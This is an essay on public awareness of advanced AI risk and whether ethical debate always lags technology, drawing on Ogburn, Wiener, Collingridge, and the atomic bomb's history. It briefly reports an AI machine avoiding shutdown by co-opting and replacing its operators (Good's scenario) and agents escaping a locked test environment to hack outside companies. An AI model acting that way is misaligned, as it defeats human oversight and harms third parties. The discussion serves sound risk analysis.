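# Public awareness of advanced AI risk, and whether ethical debate always comes after the technology

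## What is meant by public awareness, and by debate that comes too late

Public awareness of advanced AI risk is the extent to which people outside the field know that artificial intelligence might do catastrophic harm. Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, including systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers, campaigners and some heads of AI companies have tried in the past few years to raise that awareness. Many of them argue from history that societies begin to debate the ethics of a technology only once it is in use and write the laws even later, and that this would be too late for AI.

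Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argued in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that people should be having the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed, and should remember that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". The physicists did talk in advance, but without the public, whereas epidemiologists warned openly of pandemics for years and few people took notice. Experts can debate early while everyone else debates late, so anyone who says that "society" is always late has to say whose debate they mean.

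### Three claims in one

The lag claim is the claim that ethical debate, public understanding and law regularly arrive after a technology is already in use. In that plain form it concerns timing and nothing else. People who apply it to AI usually mean three things at once:

1. Debate comes late.
2. The lateness does harm that an earlier debate would have prevented.
3. Raising public awareness sooner would bring the debate forward and improve what governments and companies then do.

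Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Hardly anyone debated the ethics of the ballpoint pen before it went on sale, and there is little sign that the delay hurt anyone. Late debate may do real damage that public awareness would not prevent, if the decisions lie with a few dozen officials and engineers who would act the same whether or not voters were watching. Even an early and vigorous debate may produce a bad rule, since people who argue about a technology before it exists can be wrong about what it will do.

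These claims also need different evidence. Dates can settle whether a debate came late, but whether the delay did harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, and there is no record of that. Showing that awareness helps would take evidence that campaigns change what people think, that the change lasts, and that it reaches the people who make the decisions.

When debate about a technology comes too late, the harm can usually still be reduced. People died for decades in cars without seat belts before legislators required them. Those who fear an existential catastrophe from AI add the premise that nobody would get the chance to correct the mistake. If they are right, a good record of late correction elsewhere is no comfort, but if they are wrong, AI looks like one more technology that societies will regulate clumsily and after the fact. A fair amount of the disagreement about public awareness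 is therefore disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

### What people fear from advanced AI

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) used nearly the same wording, asking the audience of a Harvard lecture about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because the harm must be permanent, a disaster that kills millions but leaves the survivors able to rebuild falls outside the definition.

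Most AI risk scenarios fall into two groups, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In one, people misuse AI, for instance to create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. In the other, the AI itself escapes human control.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the core of the argument about losing control of AI in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The makers would therefore need to give the machine the right aims at the start, because they could correct it later only if it let them. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes Good's 1970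 explanation of how a clever enough machine could avoid being switched off. It could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. If its aims were wrong and nobody could stop it, the loss would be permanent.

Critics dispute every step, including how fast machines could improve themselves and whether they would pursue aims of their own. The ABC7 report's verdict on how reasonable the fears are in 2026 is "No one knows." However, the step about machines designing machines has moved closer to practice. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be nearing the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

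### Hearing of a danger, ranking it, explaining it

Awareness of a danger means having heard of it or naming it without a prompt. Suppose Denise, a bus driver, has seen a clip on her phone about AI wiping everybody out. If a pollster asks her what could go wrong with AI and she gives that answer, she is aware of the danger.

The pollster then asks which problems the government should deal with first. Denise lists rent, hospital waiting times and the state of the roads, and she would name many other problems before AI. The issue has little salience for her, meaning that she ranks it low compared with other problems. She also lacks understanding, which is the ability to say how a danger would arise and what the proposed remedies would do. She imagines robot soldiers, and has no idea what a pause in training new models would change. She has also never taken part in deliberation, which is organised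 discussion where people hear evidence and opposing arguments before they give a judgment, as in a citizens' assembly.

Suppose the pollster then reads Denise the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She agrees, and the next day's headline counts her among a worried majority. Her answer is sincere, but it didn't require her to give anything up or rank the risk against other concerns, and she could not have explained what she was agreeing to.

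*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes awareness from knowledge. Pollsters measure awareness by how much a person has heard or read. For knowledge, they often ask people to rate their own and only sometimes test it. In the 189 public opinion studies that the review drew on, 88% of the questions concerned what people know or judge and 7% concerned behaviour. That provides little evidence for predicting what anyone would do about AI, and Dreksler and colleagues warn against inferring behaviour from opinion. Kestin and Soares did better than most by asking separately about probability, confidence, priority and earlier exposure to the arguments, but none of their questions tested whether a person could explain how the catastrophe would happen.

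Which of these a campaign raises matters a good deal for the third part of the lag claim. Politicians respond, if at all, to issues that voters rank high, and a debate worth having needs at least some people who understand the subject. A million more people in Denise's position would not move the issue up voters' rankings or add to the number who understand it.

### Before what?

"Before it arrives" sounds like a date, but a technology arrives several times. Debate can begin at any of five points.

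| Debate begins at | What exists by then | What the debate is still ahead of |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | An argument, a calculation or a story | Any proof that the thing works |
| Laboratory demonstration | A working example in its makers' hands | Any user outside the laboratory |
| First use | A first patient, customer or army | The spread into ordinary life |
| Wide use | Many users and a record of effects | The point at which change becomes very costly |
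| Entrenchment | Money, habits and infrastructure that depend on it | Only the technology that replaces it |

Two historians could agree on every date in a technology's history and still disagree about whether the public debated it in time, because they could set different deadlines. A debate that opens when the technology is first used is late if it should have begun during laboratory research, but early if it only had to begin before the technology became entrenched. The simplest version of the claim that ethical debate lags behind technology sets the deadline at first use. The drawback of an earlier deadline is that people at the idea stage can still change almost anything but know little about what needs changing, which theorists call the Collingridge dilemma.

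AI belongs in several rows of the table at once. Chatbots are in wide use. Superintelligence, which *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, is still an idea. Laboratory demonstrations fall between the two. Axios reported one that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, in which the company's agents got out of a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Those companies had not agreed to be part of the demonstration.

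The people most worried about extinction think the debate must happen before a system is built, not just before its first use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put that deadline in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If a system could escape its makers during testing, the demonstration, the first use and the disaster might all fall in the same week. A debate held before first use could then still come too late.

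### The warnings, from 1951 to 2026

Warnings about AI came very early, if we judge by when the ideas were expressed. In 1951 Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should "expect the machines to take control". He gave that talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, on a BBC Home Service discussion programme produced in Manchester. In May of the same year he also spoke on the BBC's highbrow Third Programme about whether digital computers could think. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts the usual audience for a Third Programme broadcast at around 90,000, compared with a few million for popular programmes on other BBC stations. Another speaker in the series, Douglas Hartree, had already assured listeners that a computer carried out its instructions blindly. Jones found one review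 of the May talk, by Martin Armstrong, who disliked the idea of a thinking machine not out of fear but because he thought it misused the word "think".

Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is less clearly a warning than its reputation suggests. Good opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The famous passage, which Vernor Vinge reprinted in *Technological Singularity*, describes the first ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century. A public that trusted this date would have prepared too early, which is a common risk with early warnings.

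By 1970 Good had proposed an association to study the question, and he hoped the safeguards would be "thoroughly discussed" by 1980. The timeline by lukeprog has two entries for the years between, a 1974 article and a 1977 novel about a program that takes over computer networks. It shows no sign of the discussion Good hoped for, but it may leave out a lot because it is incomplete and lists only new ideas.

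The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). The open letters followed nine years later, after chatbots had reached the public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They hoped that a short statement would "open up discussion".

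On 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), the Future of Life Institute released a statement that went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety put the number of signatures at more than 50,000. The prohibition would stay until there was both broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition makes public opinion part of the policy, and it is ambiguous in a familiar way, since Denise could give her buy-in without understanding the issue.

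In 2026 many of the warnings came from inside the companies. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build ways to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it says could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories range from Soares to Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, so a signature is poor evidence that the signer expects extinction. Anthropic sold shares to the public the next day and raised more than $81 billion, a record according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

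Turing's broadcasts came seventy-two years before the extinction statement. If the lag claim meant that nobody warns about a technology until it is in use, AI would be a counterexample. The dates don't show whether the public heard the warnings, whether hearing them led to anything more than Denise's kind of awareness, or what governments and companies then did.

Theories of technology and law suggest why debate might fall behind, though their critics cite cases where it did not. The histories of the atomic bomb, genetic engineering and IVF provide dates and consequences, but people remember all three technologies because they caused an argument. Organisers of early engagement programmes tried to prevent the delay by involving the public while research was still under way. Surveys measure how many people have heard of the danger and how many rank it high, but only on one day and for one wording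 of the questions. In controlled experiments, researchers can isolate what a particular message does to belief, though often only for a short time. Sudden events shift the attention of whole countries, but without a control group. The record of policy bears most directly on the last link, between what the public thinks and what governments and companies do.

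## Theories of why ethics and law fall behind technology, and their critics

Scholars who think that ethics and law fall behind technology disagree about why. Some blame slow legislatures. Others blame ignorance of what a technology will do, machines that act faster than people can think, or a lack of suitable concepts. The cause affects whether raising public awareness would help. An alarmed public might push legislators to act sooner, but it cannot tell them what a technology will do if nobody knows yet.

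### Slow laws

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the idea its classic form in 1922 and called it cultural lag. He distinguished a society's material culture, such as its tools and machines, from its adaptive culture, the laws, customs and policies by which people adjust to those things. Adaptive culture usually changes after material culture does, and in the meantime people live under rules that suited the old conditions better than the new ones.

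Ogburn's most detailed case was workplace injury in the United States. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were rare, and an injured worker could reasonably sue whoever had been careless. Factories and railways made accidents common, but the law of negligence stayed in force, and around 1840 judges began letting employers avoid paying by arguing that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been partly careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Compensation laws, which pay the injured without a lawsuit, would have suited industrial conditions better. Ogburn judged that the country needed them by some point between 1850 and 1870. No state had such a law in force before 1910, and most industrial states had one by 1915, so the lag was about half a century. Ogburn estimated that 300,000 men in industrial jobs died in accidents between 1870 and 1910, assuming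 that the accident rate of 1913 had held throughout.

Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884 that Americans could have copied much sooner than they did. Ogburn pointed out that most state legislatures met only every two years, and that Americans valued individualism in business and family life, which made it harder to give up in social policy. The injured workers were also only one class in the society that had to change the law. Ogburn thought that a population made up entirely of industrial workers would have acted sooner. If so, the injured lacked power more than information, which suggests that a campaign that only informs people may not be enough.

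Ogburn accepted that a society could adapt to a technology in advance, but thought this would take a very high degree of planning, prediction and control. The theory's weak point is that identifying a lag requires judging when people began to need a law, and someone who thought compensation laws a bad idea would find no lag at all. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's career, critics attacked cultural lag as subjective. The idea stayed popular because it let social scientists take sides on social issues while appearing impartial, and the arrival of atomic power briefly revived it.

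The modern version is the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. The writer Larry Downes argued in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. Downes was mostly cheerful about this, but many legal scholars are not, and some add that government oversight has itself become slower, which widens the gap further.

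AI could advance a long way while a law waits to take effect. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete in half of attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks. If the trend held, models would manage tasks of about 860 hours, or some five months of full-time work, by the time the measures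 applied.

A small change in the trend makes a large difference to the result. The time horizon grew from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours some twenty months later, doubling every 4.2 months. This comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between. At this slower rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of a little under 20 in 18 months.

The example also leaves a good deal out. An employer cannot entrust a five-month project to a model that fails half the time. Software tasks are only one kind of work, and a time horizon does not measure how many people use a model or what harm they do with it. The 18 months exclude the time Congress takes to pass the bill. Most importantly, a rule doesn't have to change every time the technology does. A duty to test models before release would apply equally to a 27-hour model and an 860-hour one, although regulators would need harder tests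 for the latter.

Old laws can also cover new inventions. *The technology triad* (Hopster and Maas, 2023) describes three ways a legal system can respond to a new technology: apply an existing rule by analogy, extend or modify the rule, or write a new one. Lawyers can, for instance, apply existing weapons law to autonomous weapons. US copyright law restricts unauthorised copying "by any method now known or later developed", so its drafters provided for machines not yet invented. A historian who counts only new statutes will therefore find longer delays than one who also counts old statutes that cover the new technology.

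### Fast machines

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried about a much shorter delay. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common assumption that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course. His main evidence was draughts-playing programs that improved by studying the record of their past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it.

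Wiener argued that when a program revises its own strategy, its designer no longer effectively understands the steps it takes. People can work out what the program did, but it acts much faster than they can analyse it, so they may understand a decision only after the machine has carried it out. He concluded that human criticism of machines "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its operators. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can stop production at any time, but goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener therefore thought that people's understanding of their machines should keep up with the machines' performance. If they could not interfere with a machine once it had started, he thought they should make sure beforehand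 that its purpose was the one they wanted.

Wiener's account does not discuss legislatures, but it implies that if the operators do not notice a problem in time, the public will not either, however well informed it is about AI in general. His evidence was thin, consisting of board games, some hypothetical cases and a few stories such as the sorcerer's apprentice. He did establish that where harm comes faster than understanding, only precautions taken in advance can help. Not all uses of AI meet this condition. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, people have time to notice, complain and legislate, but they might not if an agent broke into other computers overnight.

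Wiener noticed that the opposite mismatch can also occur, because science develops over generations and a single scientist sees only a small part of the process. He thought it naive to assume that using new powers faster was always better, and urged people to imagine where those powers might lead. That is a call for ethics in advance, but he gave no method for it.

### Too early to know, too late to change

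In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma now named after him. He wrote that people at first know too little about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, and that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Entrenchment makes a technology hard to control, as happened with the car. Nobody could have regulated the first cars for causing photochemical smog, because Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist in California, did not trace the smog over Los Angeles to car exhaust until the 1950s, when the city had already grown up around driving.

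Collingridge concluded from his dilemma that, since people will make mistakes about new technologies, they should prefer technologies whose mistakes they can find quickly and correct cheaply, a quality he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling show that this differs from the way readers often take the dilemma, as an argument for regulating early. Collingridge advised governments to keep several options open and to favour low fixed costs. He saw long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and he found them in nuclear power, the space shuttle, large irrigation schemes and system-built tower blocks. He also described how planners can trap themselves by building power stations because they expect demand for electricity to rise. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, which makes the forecast seem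 right.

AI is a mixed case by these standards. The data centres where companies train large models are expensive, specialised and slow to build. A company can withdraw a chatbot in an afternoon, but once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies. The public needs less foresight to follow Collingridge's advice than the lag claim requires, because people only have to ask whether they could undo each step if it went wrong, not predict the harm.

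Genus and Stirling report one criticism of the dilemma, that Collingridge separated technology from society too sharply, when engineers, users and institutions shape a technology throughout its development and can intervene at any stage. They add that he never said how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people could gain influence over the powerful. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that this is a true dilemma.

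The historical record is a better test than any of these arguments. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with about forty years of managing environmental and safety risks. Read strictly, the dilemma implies that no society could control a technology's harms, but some plainly have. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, for instance by emitting a known pollutant. They were usually late, but they caught up. For example, millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up.

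Civil aviation and nuclear power did well for another reason. Engineers could not calculate every way an accident might happen, so they built in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. The article counts nuclear power as a success despite Chernobyl, putting the projected cancer deaths from that accident at about 4,000, against an estimated 13,200 deaths from US coal-fired electricity in 2010 alone. Its other successes are cases in which some experts feared that research itself could cause a catastrophe, such as early work on recombinant DNA and new particle colliders. Very little was known about the danger, but public funders could stop the work, and the research community was small enough to argue the matter out.

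Risks were harder to manage when the cause of harm had to be discovered, as when chemists found in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, or when the harm depended on how people behaved, as with smartphones and driving. The article's last difficult group consists of loosely defined technologies that each go by a single name, including AI. A law aimed at "AI" may cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones, and a debate about "AI" in general easily becomes a quarrel about definitions.

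This record counts against the idea that late rules always lead to lasting harm, but it is weaker evidence about irreversible harm. The article acknowledges that even the apparent successes with catastrophic research risks might have been luck. Advanced AI also lacks one of the conditions that helped in those cases. Private companies pay for most of the leading research, so a public funder cannot halt it by withholding a grant.

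### Missing concepts

In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the philosopher James Moor argued that computers give people new capabilities and therefore new choices, for which they often have no policy or only an inadequate one. He called this a policy vacuum. Often there is also a conceptual vacuum, in which people cannot write a sensible policy because they have not worked out what they are dealing with. Moor saw these vacuums, rather than the speed of technological change, as the main difficulty.

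Hopster and Maas give the recent example of cryptocurrencies, which different regulators have classified as a currency, a security and a commodity. Each classification brings different rules. Faster legislation would not have solved this problem, and might have written the confusion into law sooner. Autonomous weapons raise a harder version of the problem. Some scholars argue that when such a weapon kills unlawfully, no person may be properly responsible, so the existing rules on conduct in war cannot work as intended.

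Technology can also change the standards by which people judge it. Hopster and Maas cite the argument that information technologies are altering what people mean by truth and trust. If that argument is right, people who debate a technology before it arrives judge it by different standards from people who debate it afterwards. The earlier standards may not last once the technology is in use, but by then people may also have become used to things that they should have resisted. Those who claim that ethics lags behind technology assume that the earlier judgment is better, which they need to argue for separately.

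Moor's account implies that people cannot fill a conceptual vacuum merely by hearing of a danger. If this vacuum is the main obstacle, philosophers and lawyers have to do much of the conceptual work, and public awareness helps chiefly by giving them a reason to start.

### Is it really a race?

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, and J. Benjamin Hurlbut, of Arizona State University, object to the idea behind most of these theories that science runs ahead while law and ethics struggle to catch up. They regard this idea of a "law lag" as a political device. It treats the direction of the technology as already set, so people who accept it stop asking whether the technology should go that way. They also tend to let scientists define the problem, since scientists seem best able to see what is coming.

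In *Principles for Moving Forward, Lessons from Looking Back*, a talk on gene editing, Hurlbut gives the example of the remark that editing the human germline, which changes the genes that children inherit, "is going to happen" and that only the naive think otherwise. Hurlbut calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. If officials believe it, they will not put much effort into a prohibition, and the lack of a prohibition then helps make the prediction true.

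Some of the lag may also be voluntary. Hurlbut quotes someone who understood the concern about where the research might lead but was going to "worry about that when I get there". By the time researchers get there, the earlier objections can look out of date. Another speaker explained that people had drawn a line against the practice mostly because nobody knew how to do it. In that case, people set an ethical limit before the technology existed and dropped it once the practice became possible.

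Some people outside science also raised concerns early. In 1980, decades before anyone edited a human embryo, the leaders of three American religious organisations (one Protestant and Orthodox, one Jewish and one Catholic) wrote to the Carter administration about the dangers of genetic engineering. Hurlbut also recalls Senator Ted Kennedy's complaint that the scientists at Asilomar, the 1975 meeting on the safety of recombinant DNA research, were making public policy "in private".

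The critique is strongest against people who use the lag as a reason to leave decisions to insiders. It doesn't show that the dates are wrong, since injured American workers did wait decades for compensation. In the AI debate, the people who come closest to treating the technology's course as fixed are developers who argue that a rival will build it if they don't. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence reject that premise. The other half of the critique may still apply to them if they define the problem in advance and ask the public only to catch up.

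### Can ethics come first?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that much of the early ethical debate meant to keep ethics from falling behind technology goes wrong. In 2007, writing about nanotechnology, he described arguments that if a technology ever allowed people to do some remarkable thing, then society would face certain moral problems, so ethicists should deal with those problems now. People then forget the "if" and treat a mere possibility as a fact that demands a response. Because attention is limited, the imagined problem takes time and effort from real ones.

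The slip Nordmann describes, treating a possibility as a fact, is easy to make about AI. For example, someone might argue that if a system could improve itself without limit, its makers would lose control of it, so governments must prepare for the loss of control. The conclusion depends on how likely unlimited self-improvement is, and a reader who has followed three chapters about the consequences may forget to ask. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive by the date he predicted, which shows how far off such a step can be. But the slip is avoidable. An engineer can design a dam for a flood that may never come without assuming that it will. The engineer needs some estimate of how likely the flood is and how bad it would be, and ethicists of new technology have to say where they would get theirs.

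Anticipatory ethics, the ethical analysis of a technology's likely uses while it is still in development, is one attempt to do this. Brey's *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (2017) compares it with four competing approaches.

| Approach | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Examines features that the technology will have however people develop it | Needs little or no speculation | Covers only a few, very general issues |
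| Anticipatory | Combines forecasts or scenarios with ethical analysis | Can examine future products and uses in detail | Rests on uncertain information about the future |
| Risk-based | Estimates the likelihood and severity of harms and judges them ethically | Can give numbers | The numbers are often contentious, and other effects drop out |
| Experimental | Treats the introduction of the technology as a social experiment, under conditions | Lets people learn step by step where foresight fails | Postpones the verdict on the technology itself |
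| Participatory | Has the public or affected groups make the ethical judgment | Brings in more viewpoints and the people who shape the technology | Equal and serious discussion is hard to arrange, and participants may lack foresight |

Brey prefers the anticipatory approach, partly because it can absorb some of the others. Analysts first describe plausible futures, using methods such as scenarios, trend analysis and repeated anonymous surveys of experts. They then look for ethical issues in those futures and weigh them. They do this separately for the technology in general, for particular products and for particular uses. For example, a phone app that sends personal data to its maker raises a privacy problem whoever uses it, whereas a 3D printer becomes a problem when someone prints an illegal weapon.

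The experimental approach seems the natural choice for anyone who distrusts forecasts. Brey describes a version by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, which sets thirteen conditions for a responsible experiment. These include containing hazards as far as reasonably possible, informing the people involved and getting approval from a democratically legitimate body. The approach suits technologies whose failures are small and local, and is least useful where people fear extinction, because nobody could learn from an experiment that caused it.

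Participatory methods partly address Hurlbut's question about who sets the terms. But participants still need a picture of the future to discuss, and if experts provide it, they keep much of their power to define the problem.

Brey says that traditional forecasting has had only limited success and that nobody has thoroughly tested the newer methods. Analysts now tend to describe several plausible futures without predicting which will happen. They do better over one to five years than over thirty, and better when companies are already designing particular products. For example, if firms are building household robots that record personal information, a risk to privacy is easy to foresee. But Brey thought that nobody could reliably know whether robots with superhuman intelligence and consciousness would exist within thirty years.

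That rule of thumb may be too generous for AI. If METR's trend continued for five years, it would produce more than sixteen doublings, an increase by a factor of about 100,000. Few people would expect a forecast of social effects to remain accurate through a change that large, even if the trend slowed considerably.

Defenders of anticipatory ethics for AI therefore measure distance instead by how closely a future system would resemble existing ones, and how closely the world around it would resemble the present. While both are similar enough, a limit they call the technological horizon, ethicists can reason from what they know about today's models, companies and laws. They pick out one feature of a system and ask which harms or benefits it would make more likely, without trying to predict how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents that act for people online would enter an economy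 in which a few large platforms already have great power, so they could concentrate that power further. This claim keeps the "if" that Nordmann found missing, and it identifies something that designers or regulators could change.

People disagree about whether the most powerful future systems fall within this horizon. Those who think they do argue that today's leading AI companies would probably build them, using designs related to current ones, so people can already influence them. But the method assumes that most of society stays the same, and a technology that transformed every part of society would break that assumption. Anticipatory ethics is therefore more reliable for the period in which such systems are first built and released than for the world that might follow.

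Its defenders can point to at least one apparent success. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning in decisions about people would discriminate against minorities. They proposed remedies and argued against using the worst systems, and the harm so far has been smaller than a reader of their warnings might have expected. The warnings may have worked, or they may have been exaggerated. Nobody can tell which from the outcome alone, and the same problem arises with any warning that people heed.

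Researchers would have to measure whether concern about distant risks reduces concern about present ones. Even if it does, present harms would not necessarily deserve all the attention, since future harms might be much worse.

### What would count against the lag claim

Ogburn's difficulty with the starting date shows how easy it is to protect the lag claim from evidence, since anyone can find a delay by deciding that society should have acted sooner. A fair test needs dates that do not depend on that decision: when people first used the technology, when people outside the profession first argued about it widely, and when a binding rule first applied to it. Researchers could then test each part of the claim separately.

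- **On timing:** it would count against the claim if public argument or an applicable law came before first use in a large share of technologies. One such case disproves "always" but not "regularly". The sample would have to include dull technologies as well as famous ones, and old laws that courts could apply without amendment.
- **On harm:** it would count against the claim if countries that debated or legislated late did no worse than countries that did so early. Ogburn tried a comparison of this kind. Between 1906 and 1910 the United States, which was late to adopt compensation laws, had the highest rate of fatal accidents among 23 countries with data, nearly twice that of Germany. He did not put the whole difference down to the law, and countries differ in too many ways for a comparison like this to be decisive.
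- **On awareness:** it would count against the claim if the public learned of a danger early and ranked it high, and officials and companies went on as before. So would cases in which early alarm produced rules that did more harm than good.

Private discussion among experts should not count as public debate, however early it happens. But defenders of the lag claim should not dismiss a real public debate because it overlooked the problem that later turned out to matter most. That debate was mistaken rather than late, so holding it earlier would not have helped.

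## The atomic bomb: a technology revealed to the public all at once

A case history can show how a debate came early or late, including who knew about the technology, who kept quiet, and whether anyone in power listened, but not how often debates come late. To find that out, a historian would need a sample of technologies chosen without regard to how the argument over them went. People who cite history in debates about AI rarely choose cases that way. They cite the ones everyone remembers, and people mostly remember a technology because it caused a disaster or a quarrel.

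Relying on famous cases can badly distort estimates of how often debate comes late. Suppose that public debate came late for 100 of 200 technologies. One in five of the late cases becomes famous, because some of them ended badly, but only one in twenty of the early cases does. Someone who knew only the resulting 20 late cases and 5 early ones would think that debate comes late 80% of the time. The bias can also run the other way, since a loud early debate can make a technology famous too. If people abandoned a technology after early objections, historians may find little record of it.

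The atomic bomb is a famous but highly unusual case because a wartime government kept it secret, so it is a poor guide to how long debate usually lags behind a technology. But the public learned of it in a single day, pollsters were asking about it within weeks, and scientists had written down beforehand what effects they expected the revelation to have. Few other cases allow such a direct comparison between insiders' predictions about the public and what the public then thought.

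### Secrecy before Hiroshima

Americans had read about atomic energy before the war. Farrell (1995), in *Making (Common) Sense of the Bomb in the First Nuclear War*, counts more than 100 scientific papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, in 1939 alone, and newspapers soon covered the subject. In July 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer told readers of *Collier's*, a popular magazine, that atomic power would make the good life cheap for everyone and war obsolete. The public therefore discussed atomic power to some extent while it was still an idea, but Langer's article treated readers as future customers and mentioned few dangers.

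Then the discussion stopped. On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, who ran the US Office of Censorship, asked editors not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of related subjects. According to the New York Review of Science Fiction (2017), his confidential note went to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country. Compliance was voluntary, but after *Astounding Science-Fiction* printed a story about an atomic bomb in March 1944, government agents visited the author and the editor and demanded an end to such stories. The editor, John Campbell, answered that readers were so used to them that a sudden absence would look more suspicious.

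Even Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb while he was vice-president. He had his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president. Farrell concludes that before August 1945 there was no public opinion about the bomb "because there was no public information".

A few insiders tried to have knowledge of the bomb shared more widely. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to share atomic energy with other countries and put it under joint control. The two leaders instead reaffirmed their commitment to secrecy and agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated in case he leaked information to the Russians.

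Public debate about the atomic bomb was delayed because the people in charge kept it secret while they were fighting a war. None of the usual theories of lag explains this delay, since they had a fair idea of what the bomb would do, and hardly any legislators knew there was anything to legislate about. AI companies' unreleased models raise a much milder version of the problem, because the public at least knows that AI exists.

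### The Franck Report

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test explosion and eight weeks before Hiroshima, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret memorandum on the bomb's political consequences. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had fled Germany, chaired the group. The scientists described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

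The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. Scientists elsewhere understood the basic physics, and Soviet researchers could retrace the American work within a few years. Buying up the world's uranium would not stop them, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. A bigger stockpile would not make the United States safe either, because its industry and population were crowded into a few large cities, and a rival who expected to be outgunned might be tempted to strike first. The country could protect itself only through an international agreement with real inspection or by moving people and industry out of the large cities.

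Franck and colleagues thought that every great power had reason to want an agreement, and that only mistrust stood in the way. They therefore attached "great, perhaps fateful importance" to how the world first learned of the bomb. If the United States built the bomb secretly and dropped it on a city without warning, other countries would find it hard to trust American proposals to abolish such weapons. The group suggested exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. The United States could then say that it had the weapon, had not used it, and was ready to renounce it if others would join in controlling it.

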